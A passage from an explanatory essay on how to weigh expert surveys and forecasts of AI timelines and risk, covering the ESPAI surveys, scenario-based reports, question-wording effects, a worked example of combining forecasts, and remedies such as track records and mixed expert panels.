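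He also argues that disagreement among experts doesn't justify doing nothing. If 30% of experts said that your aeroplane was going to explode and 70% said it wasn't, you should treat the risk as serious. This works for aeroplanes because a passenger can take another flight at little cost, but slowing AI down could be expensive. A precaution is worth taking if the chance of disaster is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Spending $1 billion to prevent a $50 billion loss makes sense if the chance is above 2%, while spending $10 billion requires a chance above 20%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 30% should therefore agree about the $1 billion precaution but disagree about the $10 billion one. A rough survey may be enough to decide on cheap precautions but not on expensive ones.

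Grace and colleagues, who run ESPAI, are cautious about their own results. They describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", who may also know little about the non-technical influences on progress. They recommend combining surveys with other noisy methods, such as extending trends, studying similar past events and building economic models. But results from these other methods vary even more than the researchers' forecasts. The explicit models that Grace and colleagues cite have 50% dates from 2052 to after 3000, so anyone combining them still has to decide how much weight to give each.

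The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence for policymakers, mostly avoids the problem by presenting four OECD scenarios for 2030 instead of a date. In the slowest, progress stalls and AI still needs a lot of human help. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. The report treats all four as plausible because "researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will have certain capabilities". It does use the Forecasting Research Institute's panel for narrower questions, such as the share of US electricity AI will consume in 2030 (7.4%).

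Scenarios discourage governments from planning around a single date that may be wrong. However, a government with a limited budget needs to know whether the fastest scenario has a 2% or a 20% chance, and a list of plausible futures doesn't include probabilities. Such reports also go out of date quickly. The February 2026 edition put the 80% time horizon at 20 to 30 minutes, but METR measured one of more than three hours in May.

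### Are the surveys worth anything?

The usual defence of surveys is that guessing is unavoidable. AI Impacts points out that a government deciding whether to regulate a technology or rush it already relies on a guess about the future. The guesses of many fairly well-informed people will often be better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. This is a good reason to look at the survey, but it shows only that researchers are likely to guess better than someone who hasn't thought about the question. AI Impacts thinks the results should often lead to more careful analysis rather than to action based on the exact numbers.

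Some critics consider the surveys almost worthless because the wording determines the answer. Grace and colleagues partly agree, writing that if apparently unimportant changes to a question have large effects, even the average answer isn't an accurate guide.

The criticism is most serious for estimates of extinction risk. College graduates gave far lower estimates after seeing examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Perhaps researchers who say 5% also mean something far smaller. AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001%, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as attempts to write a tiny number.

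This reply makes it unlikely that researchers mistyped their beliefs, but it doesn't show that they would still say 5% after reading about lightning. ESPAI could test this by showing the same examples to a random half of its respondents.

Wording affects timelines much less. They differ by a factor of about four between the questions on tasks and occupations, and wording can't easily explain why they have moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by RAND, rates the shift towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal and specific dates as a weak one. But these ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they are. Forecasters who all saw ChatGPT could have moved their dates together, and too far.

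Another defence of surveys is that they show what researchers believe. According to AI Impacts, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about human extinction. If true, this would be a strong reason for the public to relax, but a survey can disprove it even if every respondent is a poor forecaster.

The 2023 ESPAI sets a lower limit on how many researchers are worried. About 1,000 of the 2,704 people who answered its question on long-run outcomes gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Even if everyone who ignored the survey thought the risk was zero, those 1,000 would be more than 5% of the 18,459 researchers it reached. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, in which 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. In ESPAI, 70% wanted society to give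 AI safety research a higher priority, a question that didn't require them to estimate probabilities.

The survey result sets a lower limit on how concerned researchers are, but not on how dangerous AI is, because the worried researchers could all be wrong. AI Impacts also admits that it isn't clear what respondents have in mind, since the question covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction. The result justifies investigating the risk, but it isn't enough for a government to decide what to do about it or how soon.

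### A worked example

Suppose a reader's median forecast for HLMI is 30 years away and the survey's is 18. It makes sense to combine them on a logarithmic scale, where the difference between 10 and 20 years counts as much as that between 50 and 100. If each forecast has a standard deviation of 1 on this scale (using natural logarithms), the reader's forecast gives about a two-thirds chance that HLMI will arrive in 11 to 82 years.

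She may think researchers are biased. If she knows the direction, she can multiply their forecast by a correction *k*, which is 2 if they usually expect AI in half the time it really takes. If she doesn't know the direction, she can add a bias that averages zero and has a standard deviation of τ. The weight *w* on the survey and the combined median *m* are then

$$w=\frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2+\sigma_{\text{survey}}^2+\tau^2},\qquad \ln m=(1-w)\ln 30+w\ln(18k)$$

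| What she thinks of the researchers | Corrected survey median | Weight on survey | Combined median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 18 years | 50% | 23 years |
| Too early by a factor of two | 36 years | 50% | 33 years |
| Too late by a factor of two | 9 years | 50% | 16 years |
| Biased in an unknown direction (τ = 0.7) | 18 years | 40% | 24 years |

A bias with a standard deviation of 0.7 is typically a factor of two, so the last three rows involve biases of similar size. Her estimate moves by seven to ten years if she knows the direction of the bias, but by only about one year if she doesn't, because she then gives the survey less weight. A critic who says that researchers are biased without saying which way therefore gives her little reason to change her estimate.

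The 18-year figure comes from the question about tasks in the 2024 round, while the question about occupations gave 74 years. If she trusts the two questions equally, her starting figure is the midpoint of the two answers on a logarithmic scale, about 36 years, which is a factor of two from each. By the same formula, the survey still gets 40% of the weight, but her combined median rises to 32 years. The wording of the question matters mainly because it changes the figure she starts with. The typical bias would have to be a factor of 17 to bring the survey's weight below 10%.

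The survey's standard deviation is also debatable. Grace and colleagues' 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 4 years and 50% within 24, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. Adamczewski combined the two questions and took the median respondent, which gives about 0.7. If the reader's own standard deviation is still 1 and there is no bias, the survey gets 34% of the weight at 1.4 and 67% at 0.7. If she chooses 1.4 for the survey, she should ask why she is so much more certain than the researchers.

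The formula also assumes that her errors are independent of theirs, which is unlikely if she formed her view by reading about their forecasts. In the unbiased case, a correlation of 0.5 would leave the median at 23 years but raise the combined standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.87. If she used the formula anyway, she would be too confident in a date that was roughly right.

### Reading a forecast

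Corrections should depend on the type of question. Researchers have forecast dates that were too late for mathematics and apparently too early for driving, and people tend to be too optimistic about their own projects, so it is reasonable to move an academic's date for the next mathematics benchmark earlier and a founder's date for their own product later. For HLMI, no record shows which way to correct forecasts, so a reader should give them less weight without shifting their dates.

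It also helps to check what the forecaster is predicting. RAND gives the example of a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because companies may take many years to reorganise their work around a new technology. Averaging the two dates would not produce a forecast of either event.

A reader should be careful not to correct for the same error twice. Suppose a chief executive predicts AGI in five years. The reader doubles this because optimists are more likely to run AI companies, then doubles it again because the executive needs investors, which gives 20 years. But if the reason for doubling is that events leaders predicted in the past took about twice as long as they said, that record already includes both effects, along with any benefit from inside information. The reader should double the forecast only once,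 to ten years, unless they have separate measurements of the two effects.

Forecasters who know each other, or who have read the same things, shouldn't count as fully independent. RAND notes that AI labs and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. In the 80,000 Hours table, the median of the five dates is 2029. But company leaders, Metaculus forecasters and Samotsvety are all selected for their interest in AI. If they count as one group with a date of 2027, the median of the resulting three dates is 2032. Merging them probably goes too far, since Metaculus forecasters don't see companies' unreleased models, so the fairest figure may lie between 2029 and 2032.

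Written sources can also repeat one another's errors. RAND's 2026 report cites Armstrong and Sotala's claim that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. That claim came from the spreadsheet error Grace had found ten years earlier. A reader who saw the claim in both places might think two teams had confirmed it.

Asking forecasters for their reasons makes such overlaps easier to find. One LEAP forecaster argued that if METR's trend continued, by 2030 AI would be able to do software tasks that take people weeks or months. If a second forecaster relies on the same trend, his agreement adds little. Knowing the reason also helps someone who doubts that METR's tasks resemble ordinary work see why she disagrees and what evidence would change her mind. RAND recommends finding out whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, because more data can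 settle only some of these disputes. But a detailed explanation doesn't prove that a forecast is accurate, as the specialists who overrated mathematically complex methods showed.

### Improving the forecasts

The evidence that paying forecasters makes them more accurate is weak. METR offered outside experts at least $50 for a perfect forecast of its programming trial, and they still badly misjudged the result. Larger rewards might work, but only for questions that will be answered soon. At 5% interest, $100 paid in 2047 for a correct forecast is worth about $36 today.

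Prediction markets have the same difficulty, because a long bet ties up the bettor's money. RAND adds that people with a stake in AI might try to move the price. If an early AGI date on a popular market raised the value of AI shares by 1%, an investor with $10 million in them would gain $100,000, which could be more than the investor lost on the bets. The price is easiest to move in a market with few traders, and few people want to trade on a question that may not be settled for decades.

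Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier than avoiding one. RAND reports that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Many forecasters used FrontierMath to judge progress, so they had reason to want to know too. RAND recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but discloses that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of its report, under the direction of researchers who checked the facts.

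Disclosing forecasters' financial interests lets readers decide how much to trust a forecast, but there is little evidence that it makes the forecast more accurate. Researchers could also ask respondents to an anonymous survey whether they own shares in AI companies, then publish the forecasts of owners and non-owners separately. Readers could then see how much the two groups differ, although some of the difference might arise because owners know more about AI.

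Scored track records are the most direct remedy, but they take a long time to build. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another says 60%. After 38 independent questions, the number settled so far in the 2022 tournament, the first forecaster would have the better score only about three times in four. Raising this to 95% would take about 240 questions, and more in practice because real questions about AI are often related. LEAP asks for forecasts every month, which should help, but a good record on benchmark questions may not carry over to forecasts of AGI.

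A panel that includes both AI experts and skilled forecasters removes the need to choose between them. RAND finds no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more. Averaging the two groups' probabilities limits the loss on any question to one bit relative to the better group, because the average of two probabilities is at least half of the larger one. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave the four AI results an average probability of about 25% and the superforecasters gave them 10%, so an equal mixture would have given 17%.

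Combining forecasts from different groups can't correct an error that all the groups share. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, for example, experts, superforecasters and the public made such similar forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon that no combination would have been much more accurate than one group's forecast alone.

Discussion does not reliably bring the groups together either. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of debate. Even if experts agreed completely, much uncertainty would remain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes only about half of the total variance in its experts' forecasts to disagreement between them, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.
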